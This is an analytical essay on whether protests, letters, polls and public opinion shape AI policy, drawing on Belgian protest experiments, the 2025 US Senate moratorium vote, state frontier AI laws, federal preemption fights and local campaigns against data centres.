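Much of AI policy gets little public attention. Policymakers have to decide how much computing power makes a model "frontier", which tests it must pass, whether its developer may run those tests, and how soon a company must report an accident. A one-word change to any of these rules could exempt a whole company, but it would be hard to organise a protest around. Data centres draw far more attention because residents can see them and worry about their bills. Deepfake pornography and chatbots that harm children are also easy to understand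 without technical knowledge.

A pause on AI development is a simple demand, but enforcing a treaty would depend on technical rules about chips and inspections. Protesters could win over the public and still not get the rules they want, because most supporters would stop paying attention once the treaty had been announced.

The super PACs' behaviour fits Culpepper's account. Leading the Future paid for advertisements about Donald Trump's movement rather than AI, as we would expect if it wanted lawmakers to owe it a favour without drawing voters' attention to AI. But it may simply have chosen the messages most likely to help its candidates win.

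### Showing politicians a protest

The American sociologist Charles Tilly argued that people in power judge a protest by four signals. *Worthiness* means that the protesters behave like respectable citizens. *Unity* means that they want the same thing. *Numbers* means that there are a lot of them, and *commitment* means that they will keep coming back despite hardship and inconvenience. A politician who sees all four may conclude that the protesters are a bloc of voters.

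Wouters and Walgrave (2017), in *Demonstrating Power*, tested this on 269 Belgian national and regional politicians, including 12 ministers. That was 65 percent of those they contacted. In spring 2015, each politician watched two invented television reports, each about a minute long, on a march for fairer treatment of asylum seekers. The researchers varied the four signals at random and asked how interesting the march was, how far the politician agreed with it, and whether they would act on it.

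The table shows how much the stronger version of each signal raised their answers on scales from 0 to 10.

| Signal | Weaker version | Stronger version | Importance of the issue | Agreement with protesters | Willingness to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worthiness | A broken shop window and arrests | Calm marchers | No clear effect | +0.38 | No clear effect |
| Unity | Marchers with different demands | A single demand | +0.28 | +0.35 | +0.35 |
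| Numbers | About 500, fewer than expected | Over 5,000, more than expected | +0.35 | +0.28 | +0.44 |
| Commitment | No further march planned | Second march in ten days, another planned | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |

A march with all four strong signals scored 6.4 for agreement, compared with 5.3 for a march with none. The politicians' existing views mattered far more. The models predicted that the most sympathetic kind of politician would rate the importance of the issue at 9.4, and the least sympathetic at 3.0. But sympathetic and hostile politicians reacted to the signals in much the same way. Wouters and Walgrave suspect that protests have more effect on newer issues, which could include AI, than on asylum, where most politicians made up their minds long ago.

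The experiment measured intentions rather than votes, and the politicians had agreed to watch carefully. In ordinary life they might miss the report or hear from a lobbyist an hour later. Every politician also saw a protest of some kind, so the experiment cannot show whether a march of 500 people is better than no march.

*The Complex Agenda-Setting Power of Protest*, by Walgrave and Vliegenthart, compared demonstrations on 25 issues in Belgium between 1993 and 2000 with what politicians paid attention to afterwards. Both the number and the size of demonstrations affected how much attention an issue got in parliament, government and legislation, partly through news coverage. Studying real protests avoids an artificial setting, but people may march because they already expect politicians to take up an issue soon.

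A larger turnout helped protesters less in a later experiment on 1,003 local politicians in Flanders and Brussels. Leuschner (2024), in *Experimental Evidence from Belgium on Local Politicians’ Engagement with Protests*, asked them to imagine a protest about housing in their own municipality. The protest had either 10 or 500 people, was either peaceful or involved some protesters squatting in an empty house, and made either a vague or a specific demand.

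Peaceful protest made politicians more willing to listen to the protesters, meet them and raise the issue within their party, by an average of a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. A crowd of 500 made them more likely to discuss housing with party colleagues and less likely to ignore the protest, but no more likely to listen or arrange a meeting. It also made them more inclined to send the police. A specific demand, to turn an empty office into affordable housing, worked no better than a call to solve the housing crisis.

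Left-wing politicians were about as willing to listen to the squatters as to the peaceful protesters. Leuschner thinks this may be because these politicians expected more of the squatters to be their voters. If so, politicians care who is protesting as well as how many, and a local politician may be less interested in a crowd of AI researchers from out of town than in a dozen of her constituents.

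### Letters and polls

Experiments have measured how letters and polls affect lawmakers' votes. In 2006, the political scientist Daniel Bergan worked with groups that wanted New Hampshire to ban smoking in more workplaces. Supporters emailed randomly chosen members of the state's House of Representatives. Bergan estimated that the emails made a member about 20 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. He and Richard Cole later tested phone calls about an anti-bullying bill in Michigan and found an effect of about 12 points.

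Those are large effects for a few messages, partly because of the setting. New Hampshire's House has 400 members, each representing about 3,300 people, so a handful of emails on one bill may be unusual. A member of the US House represents more than 200 times as many people and has staff to handle mail. Letters may also sway legislators less now than they did then, because language models can write plausible ones in any quantity.

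Politicians sometimes don't know what their voters think. In summer 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals for a special session of the legislature. They gave half of the legislators, chosen at random, the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote the way their constituents wanted.

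That experiment suggests that a good local poll could be a cheap alternative to a march. If a senator wrongly believes that her state wants AI companies left alone, the poll might change her vote. But she would mostly learn which side people take, while a march or a letter also shows that someone cares enough to spend time on the issue. Politicians may already know that people are worried about AI but doubt that this will affect how those people vote.

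In an experiment published in 2023, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and Daniel Schiff worked with The Future Society, a non-profit that studies AI governance, to email 7,355 American state legislators about AI policy. Some emails told a story and others offered expert information. Both drew more interest than a plain message, measured by actions such as opening links, and the stories did about as well as the expert information. This should encourage volunteers who feel unqualified to discuss AI with a politician. But opening a link doesn't show that a legislator would vote for a law, and the emails came from an organisation rather than from constituents.

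### PauseAI's theory of change

PauseAI thinks AI policy has plenty of good arguments but too few voters supporting them. Its example is an imaginary member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing on extinction risk, mostly believes it, and does nothing. Her government wants investment from AI companies, her colleagues would rather wait, and none of her constituents has ever written to her about the risk. If constituents had written to her steadily for the previous six months, she could act on the same briefing and defend her decision to colleagues.

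PauseAI says that Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian Green member of the European Parliament, agreed with its position at its February 2026 conference in Brussels but asked for more public support.

PauseAI is therefore trying to build a constituency that politicians can "see and count", and cites Tilly's four signals as the way to do it. It describes its marches as showing how large and serious that constituency is, rather than as rebellion. It also thinks politicians judge letters by how many arrive and how committed the writers seem, not by how well they write.

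PauseAI lists five conditions for a treaty: visible public support, agreement among influential people that a pause is responsible, political will in several major powers, a technical plan that is ready to use, and an organisation able to take advantage of a trigger event. It hopes to help with public support, political will and organisation. Well-known scientists and policy groups such as ControlAI would do most of the remaining work.

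Bricmont's request is weak evidence for the theory because she was already sympathetic, and because asking activists for more public support is a polite way to avoid making a commitment. A British PauseAI activist says that politicians have asked lobbyists where the protests are if AI is so important, but admits that the lack of protests may not be their real reason for doing nothing.

Governments can also act without a mass movement. PauseAI acknowledges that countries agreed to restrict human cloning without one, but argues that the commercial and military rewards of AI are much greater. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, though no march had called for it. PauseAI's leaders conceded that it would be too strong to say politicians never act without public pressure, but replied that another official can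 reverse such a decision just as quickly. The models were available again on 1 July.

Low turnout is the protesters' main weakness. In Wouters and Walgrave's experiment, the march with a disappointing turnout had 500 people. The London march of February 2026 had about 300, and even the highest estimate for November, 1,000, is much closer to the experiment's small march than to its large one. The news reports shown to politicians in the experiment also described the crowd as larger or smaller than expected, so beating expectations may help a small movement, but this becomes harder as journalists get used to larger marches.

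Organisers can control a march's unity more easily than its size. PauseAI's alliance with Pull the Plug roughly doubled turnout at the February march, but the marchers had separate complaints about billionaires, data centres and extinction. This resembled the experiment's disunited version, in which everyone seemed to have their own reason for coming. In the experiment, ten times as many marchers raised politicians' willingness to act by 0.44 points. If each doubling contributed equally, one doubling would add about 0.13 points, while mixed demands would subtract 0.35. This rough calculation from one Belgian study suggests that PauseAI gains more influence over politicians by marching alone with a single demand. An alliance may still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as recruiting.

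PauseAI's rule against illegal protest has the strongest evidence behind it, because peaceful behaviour helped in both Belgian experiments. But politicians may not distinguish PauseAI from the more disruptive Stop AI. Of the four signals, commitment has the weakest evidence. In the Belgian study, it made politicians somewhat more likely to mention the march to colleagues but had no clear effect on whether they agreed or would act.

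The experiments suggest that letters and visits work better than marches, at least while the marches are small. PauseAI's experience in Australia is consistent with this. One politician's staff claimed to a volunteer there that no constituent had ever raised AI with them. Another volunteer, in Tasmania, sent her MP a single letter and was offered a meeting. If politicians hear from so few people about AI, a dozen letters could make a noticeable difference, though each additional letter will probably matter less.

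Even a persuaded legislator has limited power over a treaty. Members of New Hampshire's House could pass a smoking ban themselves, but an Australian MP can only press her government, which would then have to influence the United States and China. One Australian volunteer first put the chance of a pause treaty at about 15 percent and has since raised that estimate, but still thinks the chance is well below half.

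## Public opinion in recent fights over AI law

Studies of hundreds of policies can show that governments tend to follow public opinion, but not whether opinion decided a particular vote. Evidence for that has to come from the details of the case. If opinion mattered, lawmakers should have changed their positions soon after voters expressed their views. Their stated reasons should resemble the voters' reasons, although politicians rarely admit that anyone pressured them. Other likely explanations should also fail to account for the vote, because a senator who votes as her constituents wish may really be helping a company or her party, or protecting her state's powers.

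The most promising evidence that public opinion influences AI law is a US Senate vote on 1 July 2025. Senators voted 99 to 1 against stopping the states from regulating AI.

### The moratorium vote

The House of Representatives passed President Trump's tax and spending bill with a clause that barred states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Republicans could pass the bill in the Senate without Democratic help because budget bills need only a simple majority there, instead of the usual 60 votes. Few people had noticed the clause. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican member of the House, voted for the bill and later said she hadn't known the clause was in it, according to Woolf in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*.

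Opposition grew in June. *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress* describes a letter from 260 state legislators, 130 of them Republicans and 129 Democrats. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* reports that 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors were also opposed. Demand Progress (2025), a left-leaning campaign group, says it prompted more than 100,000 people to warn Congress about "reckless AI policies". Other groups announced totals of 60,000 and 25,000, but some people may well have signed several appeals.

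On the last weekend of June, Ted Cruz of Texas, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, reached a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee who had opposed it. The ban would last five years and exempt some laws protecting children and musicians.

On Monday morning Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer close to Trump, phoned the broadcaster Steve Bannon and asked for the first hour of his show, *War Room*. According to The Verge, this was a big request because everyone thought the compromise had settled the matter. The Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) reports that Davis told viewers to call their senators and reject an "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists". He also texted Trump, advising him to stay neutral. Bannon and others angrily contacted Blackburn's office.

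Blackburn abandoned the compromise less than 24 hours after agreeing to it. That night she and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, proposed deleting the whole clause, and the Senate did so shortly after 4 a.m.

The margin exaggerates how many senators opposed the moratorium, since even Cruz voted to delete it. Mowshowitz (2025), in *AI Moratorium Stripped from BBB*, repeats a claim by the technology policy analyst Neil Chilson that the vote wasn't a real one. Once the moratorium was certain to fail, a near-unanimous vote spared everyone embarrassment.

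The contest was over a handful of Republicans. IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* counts Blackburn among four Republican senators who had vocally opposed the clause from the beginning. Together with all 47 senators on the Democratic side, they made 51, a bare majority. If Blackburn had kept to her compromise instead of changing her mind on the Monday, the vote could have been a tie, and an amendment fails on a tie. This count is rough, because other Republicans might have joined them anyway.

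### What moved the senators

Lobbying by large technology companies cannot explain the Senate's 99-1 vote to remove the moratorium, because those companies wanted it to pass. It was the top priority for companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025).

Party interest explains more of the moratorium's removal than public opinion does. Republican leaders and the White House had backed the moratorium, but they cared much more about the tax cuts in the same bill, which later passed the Senate by 51 votes to 50. Greene had threatened to vote against the bill if the moratorium stayed in. Leaders could have dropped it to save the tax cuts without caring what voters thought about AI.

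States' rights are the hardest rival explanation to rule out. Governors and attorneys general were defending their own powers. Blackburn argued that states had protected children and entertainers when Congress had not. Nashville's music industry had championed one of the laws at risk, which stops AI tools from copying an artist's voice without consent. Blackburn began campaigning for governor of Tennessee five weeks after the vote, so she may have had a personal interest in governors' powers.

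But states' rights alone don't explain why she dropped the deal on Monday, because they mattered just as much on Sunday, when she still had it. The obvious change was the pressure from conservative activists. She told reporters instead that there were "problems with the language", and she may have meant it. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) mentions critics who thought the exemptions would fail to protect any state law that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Bannon's colleagues say his show changed her mind, but broadcasters tend to claim credit for such things.

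Public pressure probably helped defeat the moratorium, but general disapproval was not enough. In a May 2025 poll listed by Public Citizen, nearly three in five likely voters opposed the moratorium, and the House passed it that month anyway. It failed after activists had made it widely known among Republicans, much as Culpepper's account of quiet politics would predict.

Mowshowitz, who worries about extinction himself, found that the opponents hardly mentioned it and talked instead about children, copyright, privacy and the power of technology companies. Some people in the AI safety community did join the opposition. In *Urgent*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, an activist asked readers to phone their senators every day until the clause was gone. But Leicht wrote in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* that PauseAI's contribution "paled dramatically in comparison to the Bannon-led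 push".

Leicht thinks the pressure worked because senators believed that the opposition was genuine and not the work of an organised movement. Yet Davis and Bannon organised part of it on air in a single morning, so senators evidently don't ignore every organised campaign. They may have cared more that Bannon's viewers vote in Republican primaries, and PauseAI could not claim to speak for many such voters.

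### How California and New York got their laws

The vote left the states free to legislate. By the end of 2025, California and New York had both enacted laws on frontier AI. Governor Newsom had vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, in 2024. That bill dealt with "critical harms", such as a cyberattack or a weapon that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage.

The table compares California's SB 1047 with its successor, SB 53, and with New York's RAISE Act as amended in an agreement with the governor.

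| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Vetoed, September 2024 | Signed, September 2025 | Signed, December 2025 |
| Main target | Models that cost over $100 million to train | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million a year | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million a year |
| Safety plan | Required, with yearly outside audits | Required and published, no outside audit | Required and published, no outside audit |
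| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable | No ban | No ban |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, 30% for repeat offences | $1 million | $1 million, $3 million for repeat offences |

SB 1047 would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down. SB 53 mostly makes companies publish their safety plans and follow them, so a company that decides its new model is dangerous can still release it if its published plan allows this.

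Companies objected less to SB 53, which was milder than SB 1047. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz fought SB 1047, and several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, spoke against it. Anthropic gave it only lukewarm support after winning amendments. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and OpenAI and Meta were much less hostile than before. Newsom also asked a group of experts for advice after vetoing SB 1047, and their report gave him a respectable case for a law based on transparency.

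Public opinion changed less than the bills did. In September 2024, the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a YouGov poll listed by Public Citizen found that 72 percent of Americans wanted more AI regulation, up 15 points from a year earlier. Newsom could hardly have thought that voters opposed regulation. In his veto message, he objected that the bill singled out the largest models regardless of how they were used, and that it might give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. But he later signed SB 53, which also focuses on the largest developers, so the cost to companies explains his change of mind better than the reason he gave.

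In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act with fines of up to $30 million and a ban on releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated weaker terms, close to those of California's SB 53. In both states, public support probably helped some law pass, but it did little to protect the provisions that companies disliked most, which few voters would have known about.

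### The return of preemption

*Preemption* means that federal law overrides state law. Its supporters argue that AI companies cannot follow 50 different sets of rules, and that trying to do so would help China. Opponents answer that Congress has no rules of its own to replace the states' rules. The argument continued after the Senate vote.

| Date | Proposal | Effect on state laws | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
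| July 2025 | Clause in the tax bill | No enforcement for ten years, later five | Senate deleted it |
| Late 2025 | Clause in the annual defence bill | Override | Congress left it out |
| December 2025 | Trump's executive order | Federal agencies to review and challenge them | Signed |
| June 2026 | Draft Great American AI Act | Override for three years | Sponsors moved on to a narrower bill |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Uniform national standards for frontier AI | No floor vote by mid-September |
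| September 2026 | Draft by Senate negotiators | Override | No published text by mid-September |
| December 2026 | Three frontier AI proposals | Stronger state laws survive | None is law |

Opinion was against the second attempt too. In a November 2025 poll, 57 percent of Americans opposed using the defence bill to block state AI laws and 19 percent supported it. Among Trump's voters, 43 percent were opposed, 25 percent were in favour and the rest were undecided. Trump still supported preemption, and when Congress did not pass it, he signed an executive order on 11 December directing agencies to review state AI laws and potentially challenge them (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

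An order of this kind can start lawsuits but cannot repeal a state's law. The privacy group EPIC has made that argument against each attempt since, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order does not seem to have deterred the states much. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later, and Illinois has since enacted its own frontier AI law, as American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes.

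The next attempt at preemption was more of a compromise. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept it in return for federal safety rules. He eventually persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes their draft. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Trahan wrote that she was moved by the announcement of the hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model; she did not cite the polls.

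A statement from Encode shows that campaign groups, including young people from Trahan's state, urged her to reject any bill that overrode state laws. By December she had revised the FRONTIER Act so that it no longer overrode stronger state laws, and Obernolte was not formally a sponsor.

That may have been a win for the campaigners, but the midterm elections could also explain it. Once Democrats knew they would control Congress from January, they had less reason to accept preemption in exchange for Republican support.

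### From "hoax" to guardrails

Bannon had less success when he wanted the federal government to act. In May 2026 he and more than 60 other Trump allies asked the president to require testing and approval of powerful AI models before release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that even officials who supported testing had backed away from requiring government approval.

That same week, Trump backed out of signing an executive order on AI after technology billionaires objected, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). Many people in Washington had thought he was certain to sign it, but public support for regulation was not enough to get the order signed.

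In June Trump did sign an order. It called for a voluntary framework in which companies give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement, as Lawfare explained that October in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. Bannon's side got testing, but the companies kept the right to refuse it, at least on paper. In practice the administration soon acted as if it could license models, most obviously when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two of them. Worries about hacking are a more likely cause of that decision than public opinion.

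*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes how members of Congress revived old AI bills and started new ones in September, after employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned that AI could cause human extinction. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote a letter that demanded a Senate vote on their plan for federal evaluations of AI systems and cited AI agents that had hacked into public websites. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, promoted a bill that would require a human-operated "kill switch".

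Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the Republican leader in the Senate, John Thune, was drafting a bill with Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar to let the government block unsafe models. Companies could challenge those decisions in court. A year earlier, Cruz had wanted to block state AI regulation without replacing it with federal safety rules.

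Other politicians resisted pressure to act quickly. On 14 September Trump called the idea that AI would take over the world and destroy humanity a "hoax". The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, signalled that the chamber would not act on AI before a six-week recess that ended after the election. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. That same week, however, the House passed a bill on data centres and energy costs, an issue that candidates were already advertising on.

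Trump later softened his tone, saying in early November that "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they did not leave the United States far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026). The two statements are just about compatible if the guardrails are weak.

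The White House's actions suggest a larger change than Trump's words do. In October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, which has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. An unpopular president with an election coming had good reason to look less relaxed about AI. But the warnings and the hacking incidents came in the same few months, so it is unclear from the timing how much of the change was due to voters and how much to these events.

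### Three proposals and no law

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the mildest and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to outsiders. It would also let the regulator limit how fast a company's models become more capable. That power is the closest thing in Congress to what PauseAI wants, though it falls well short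 of a treaty. Most of the bill's measures would take effect after 18 months.

Some lawmakers now say they are responding to voters. Trahan has argued that Democrats cannot wait until 2028 to deliver the protections voters are asking for. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, has told his party to answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards if it wants to win in 2028. Both were writing for a series about that year's election, so they could be expected to mention voters. Still, their statements are better evidence that public opinion influences lawmakers than Trahan's explanation in June, which was about hacking.

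Majority support is not enough to produce a statute, partly because passing a bill takes more votes than deleting a provision from one. The 47 senators on the Democratic side needed four Republicans to delete the moratorium from a budget bill, but would have needed 13 to pass an ordinary bill. That bill would also have needed floor time in the House, whose Speaker didn't want to act, and the signature of a president who opposed strong regulation. From January, Democrats will decide what comes to a vote, but a bill will still need 60 votes in the Senate and either Trump's signature or two-thirds of both chambers.

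Opponents of a bill can also disagree about everything else. Bannon and Bernie Sanders both opposed the moratorium, and neither had to say what should replace it. Supporters of a new law have to agree on who tests the models, whether companies need a licence and what happens to state laws. Preemption is especially hard to agree on because many Republicans and AI companies want it in return for federal rules, while many Democrats and state officials refuse to grant it. People who tell pollsters that the government should do more have not chosen between these options, so each side can claim their support.

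Because few people choose candidates based on AI, a lawmaker can also support regulation in general and let every specific bill fail without losing many votes. Trump's framework may make this easier, since lawmakers can say that the government is already testing models.

Congress can act when the harm is narrow and easy to understand. In spring 2025 it passed the Take It Down Act against sexual deepfakes, with wide support in both parties and an endorsement from Melania Trump. Supporters of frontier AI laws may need a crisis to get them passed. Solender points out that Congress passed major bipartisan laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns in the two years after the attack on the Capitol and the start of the pandemic. The break-in at Hugging Face led to letters and drafts, but only three months have passed since the alarm in September, and few large bills become law that quickly.

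### A law without a movement in Europe

The European Union passed a broad AI law, the AI Act, in 2024 without mass protests. According to Transformer, AI safety advocates working within regulatory bodies got testing and transparency requirements into the law.

Keeping the law on schedule has been harder. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the chip-machine maker ASML, asked for a two-year delay to important parts of it. That November the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, by up to 16 months. It did not propose the same delay for the rules on the most capable general-purpose models, which had begun to apply that August.

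The Commission had a practical reason as well as pressure from industry, because the technical standards companies were supposed to follow were not ready. Digital rights groups objected. But a late technical standard is much harder to discuss on a talk show than an "AI amnesty", and a job applicant rejected by biased software is unlikely to know that the rules meant to protect her were due in August 2026.

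## How local opposition stops data centres

A company that wants to build a data centre usually needs several public bodies to agree, so opponents can stop it by getting one of them to refuse. On a five-member city council, that takes three votes. Congress has passed no law on frontier AI, and there the need for several approvals favours the companies, because a bill has to get through both chambers and past the president.

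### The approvals a project needs

The first approval usually concerns land use. Zoning rules set out what owners may build where, and they may not allow a data centre on farmland or in an office park. If they don't, the developer has to ask the council to rezone the site, and councillors vote in public after residents have had a chance to speak. If the zoning already allows data centres, the company may need only routine permits, and opponents have much less opportunity to stop the project.

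Many projects also need an environmental review, a new power supply and permits for backup diesel generators. State regulators hold hearings on how much of the cost of new power lines a utility may pass on to its other customers. Residents who speak at these hearings can win conditions that make a project less profitable, even if they don't stop it.

A council that wants more time can declare a moratorium. The one described in the City of Monterey Park's *Notice of Exemption* stopped planning staff in the Californian city from processing pending applications for data centres or accepting new ones.

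If the council sides with the developer, residents can collect signatures to force a public vote. In Mason, Michigan, 700 signatures led the council to repeal its data-centre ordinance without a public vote, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, about 1,000 signatures forced a referendum on whether voters should have to approve large tax-financing districts, which use future property taxes to pay for development. Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026) reports that business groups sued, and that city officials largely agreed with them but still had to hold the vote. The measure passed with 66 percent. Campaigners for a statewide ban on large data centres in Ohio needed 413,488 signatures, according to MultiState.

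Residents can also vote councillors out at the next election or, in some places, recall them sooner. Voters in Festus, Missouri, removed every council member who had voted for a $6 billion data centre.

Data centres are also unusually good targets for protest. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 disputes in which people made demands of those who build or use AI. The outcome depended partly on whether the harm was tangible, whether people could attribute it to someone, and whether there was a workable alternative. A row of diesel generators near a school is tangible, the developer's name is on the application, and the council can put something else on the site. Campaigns about extinction risk have none of these advantages. The paper mostly covers well-documented disputes, so it cannot show how often such campaigns succeed.

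Opponents of a data centre can belong to different parties and have different reasons. A Republican who wants to keep farmland and a Democrat who worries about emissions can vote against the same rezoning. Fortune (2025) counted the Republican senator Josh Hawley among the critics of unchecked building, although the Trump administration had made AI infrastructure a priority.

### From proposal to ban in Monterey Park

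Monterey Park, a city of about 60,000 people east of Los Angeles, permanently banned data centres a little over two years after one was proposed there. Nearly all the opposition came in the six months before the ban.

The plan was for a data centre in an office park, with a peak demand of 49.9 megawatts and 14 diesel generators for power cuts. The City of Monterey Park's *Public Review Draft Initial Study/Mitigated Negative Declaration* (2024) concluded that, with some precautions, the project would not significantly harm the environment. The developer, HMC StratCap, later enlarged the planned building and raised the number of generators to 24.

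Many Monterey Park residents heard nothing about the proposed data centre until December 2025. Steven Kung, who lived about 1,300 feet from the site, found out when his husband showed him a social media post by a local activist group, according to LAist's *How Monterey Park residents pushed back on a data center*. He joined a campaign that held teach-ins, knocked on doors and put up yard signs. On 21 January 2026, hundreds of people packed city hall, and nearly 80 of them spoke over the course of five hours. Much of their anger was at the council for not telling them about the project. One councillor, Elizabeth Yang, whose mother lived within a mile of the site, said she now opposed data centres. The council voted unanimously for a 45-day moratorium and told staff to draft a ban.

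The developer had promised a public park, more than 200 construction jobs, and more than $5 million a year in tax revenue, or about $80 per resident. Union members came to the next big meeting, on 4 February, to support the project. Streetsblog LA's *Monterey Park to Draft Ballot Measure Banning Data Centers* (2026) describes residents booing them. People on both sides disliked the idea of a ballot measure, and one resident feared that the developer would outspend them.

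That afternoon the developer's lawyer had threatened to sue. In a letter published by the City of Monterey Park (2026), he complained that the council had reversed itself "based purely on public opposition and political pressure". The city attorney replied that the project needed both a zone change and a development agreement, a contract between the city and the developer. He wrote that both were political decisions for the council and that a court was unlikely to interfere. The lawyer maintained that the city's code already permitted data centres on the site, and if a court had agreed with him, the residents would have been in a much weaker position.

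The council then extended the moratorium to January 2027, put a ban on the June ballot and began drafting an ordinance that could take effect sooner. The city attorney called this the "belt, suspenders and girdle approach" (LAist, *Monterey Park moves to ban data centers*). HMC StratCap withdrew its application at the end of March and said it would not fight the ballot measure (LAist, *Developer pulls Monterey Park data center plan after backlash*). In June, 86 percent of voters approved the ban, which only another public vote can overturn.

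Public pressure is a convincing explanation here because both sides cited it. The developer's lawyer complained about it, and in a post quoted by CoStar, Yang, by then the mayor, credited residents who "showed up, spoke out". California's expensive land and electricity may have made the project easier to abandon.

### How many projects residents have stopped

Journalists usually cite figures from Data Center Watch, a research project of the firm 10a Labs. According to its report *Q1 2026*, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 American projects, worth about $130 billion, between January and March 2026. That roughly matched the total for all of 2025. The newest count is lower, at 45 projects worth $68 billion between April and June, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance*.

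The drop may have causes other than fading opposition. Developers may have stopped proposing projects where they expected to lose, and a single quarter with several very large projects can distort the total.

"Blocked or delayed" also combines very different outcomes. A project whose hearing is postponed by two months counts the same as one that is permanently banned, and a project counts as blocked even if the company gives up on the site and builds ten miles away. The dollar values are what developers planned to spend, not what they lost. Data Center Watch says its research is nonpartisan, but it sells detailed reports on the political risks of building, and those reports are worth more if the risks look large.

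*Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (Stan, 2026) reports that the number of opposition groups more than doubled in early 2026, to 833 in 49 states. Legislators from both parties proposed statewide moratoriums in 14 states, and Maine came within one House vote of adopting one. New York has since become the first state to pause large new data centres. San Francisco, the Canadian city of Hamilton and Thailand have also halted construction temporarily, according to Luccioni and LaCroix. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) reports that some governments now impose restrictions before anyone has proposed a project. There seems to be no complete count of local moratoriums, which towns can adopt or let lapse within weeks.

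### The ballots of 3 November 2026

Voters in 10 states voted on 41 local data centre measures on the day of the midterm elections, according to CNBC's count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of them. The table uses Bonatesta's breakdown in *Voters favored limiting data center development* (2026).

| Measure | Number | Voters' decision |
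|---|---|---|
| Partial ban, for example on large data centres only | 12 | Approved |
| Full ban | 5 | Approved |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Approved |
| New zoning rules | 2 | Approved |
| Public vote required for certain large projects | 2 | Approved |
| Non-binding statement of opposition | 2 | Approved |
| Financial guarantees from developers who want tax breaks | 1 | Approved |
| Non-binding statement of support | 7 | Rejected |
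| Rezoning of particular sites | 4 | Rejected |
| Data centres as a permitted use of one area | 1 | Rejected |
| Terms for talks with a developer | 1 | Rejected |
| Stricter review of large developments (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 | Rejected |

Nine of the industry's 40 defeats were therefore non-binding. Other totals differ slightly, probably because it takes judgement to decide which ballot questions are about data centres. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 45, again with Harwood as the only exception.

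These results do not come from a representative sample of American towns. Of the 41 measures, 21 were in Ohio (Trapnell 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). More than half began as citizens' initiatives (Mahoney 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*), so many of these places already had organised opponents. Even so, opposition extended well beyond a few activists, since 77 percent of voters sided against data centres.

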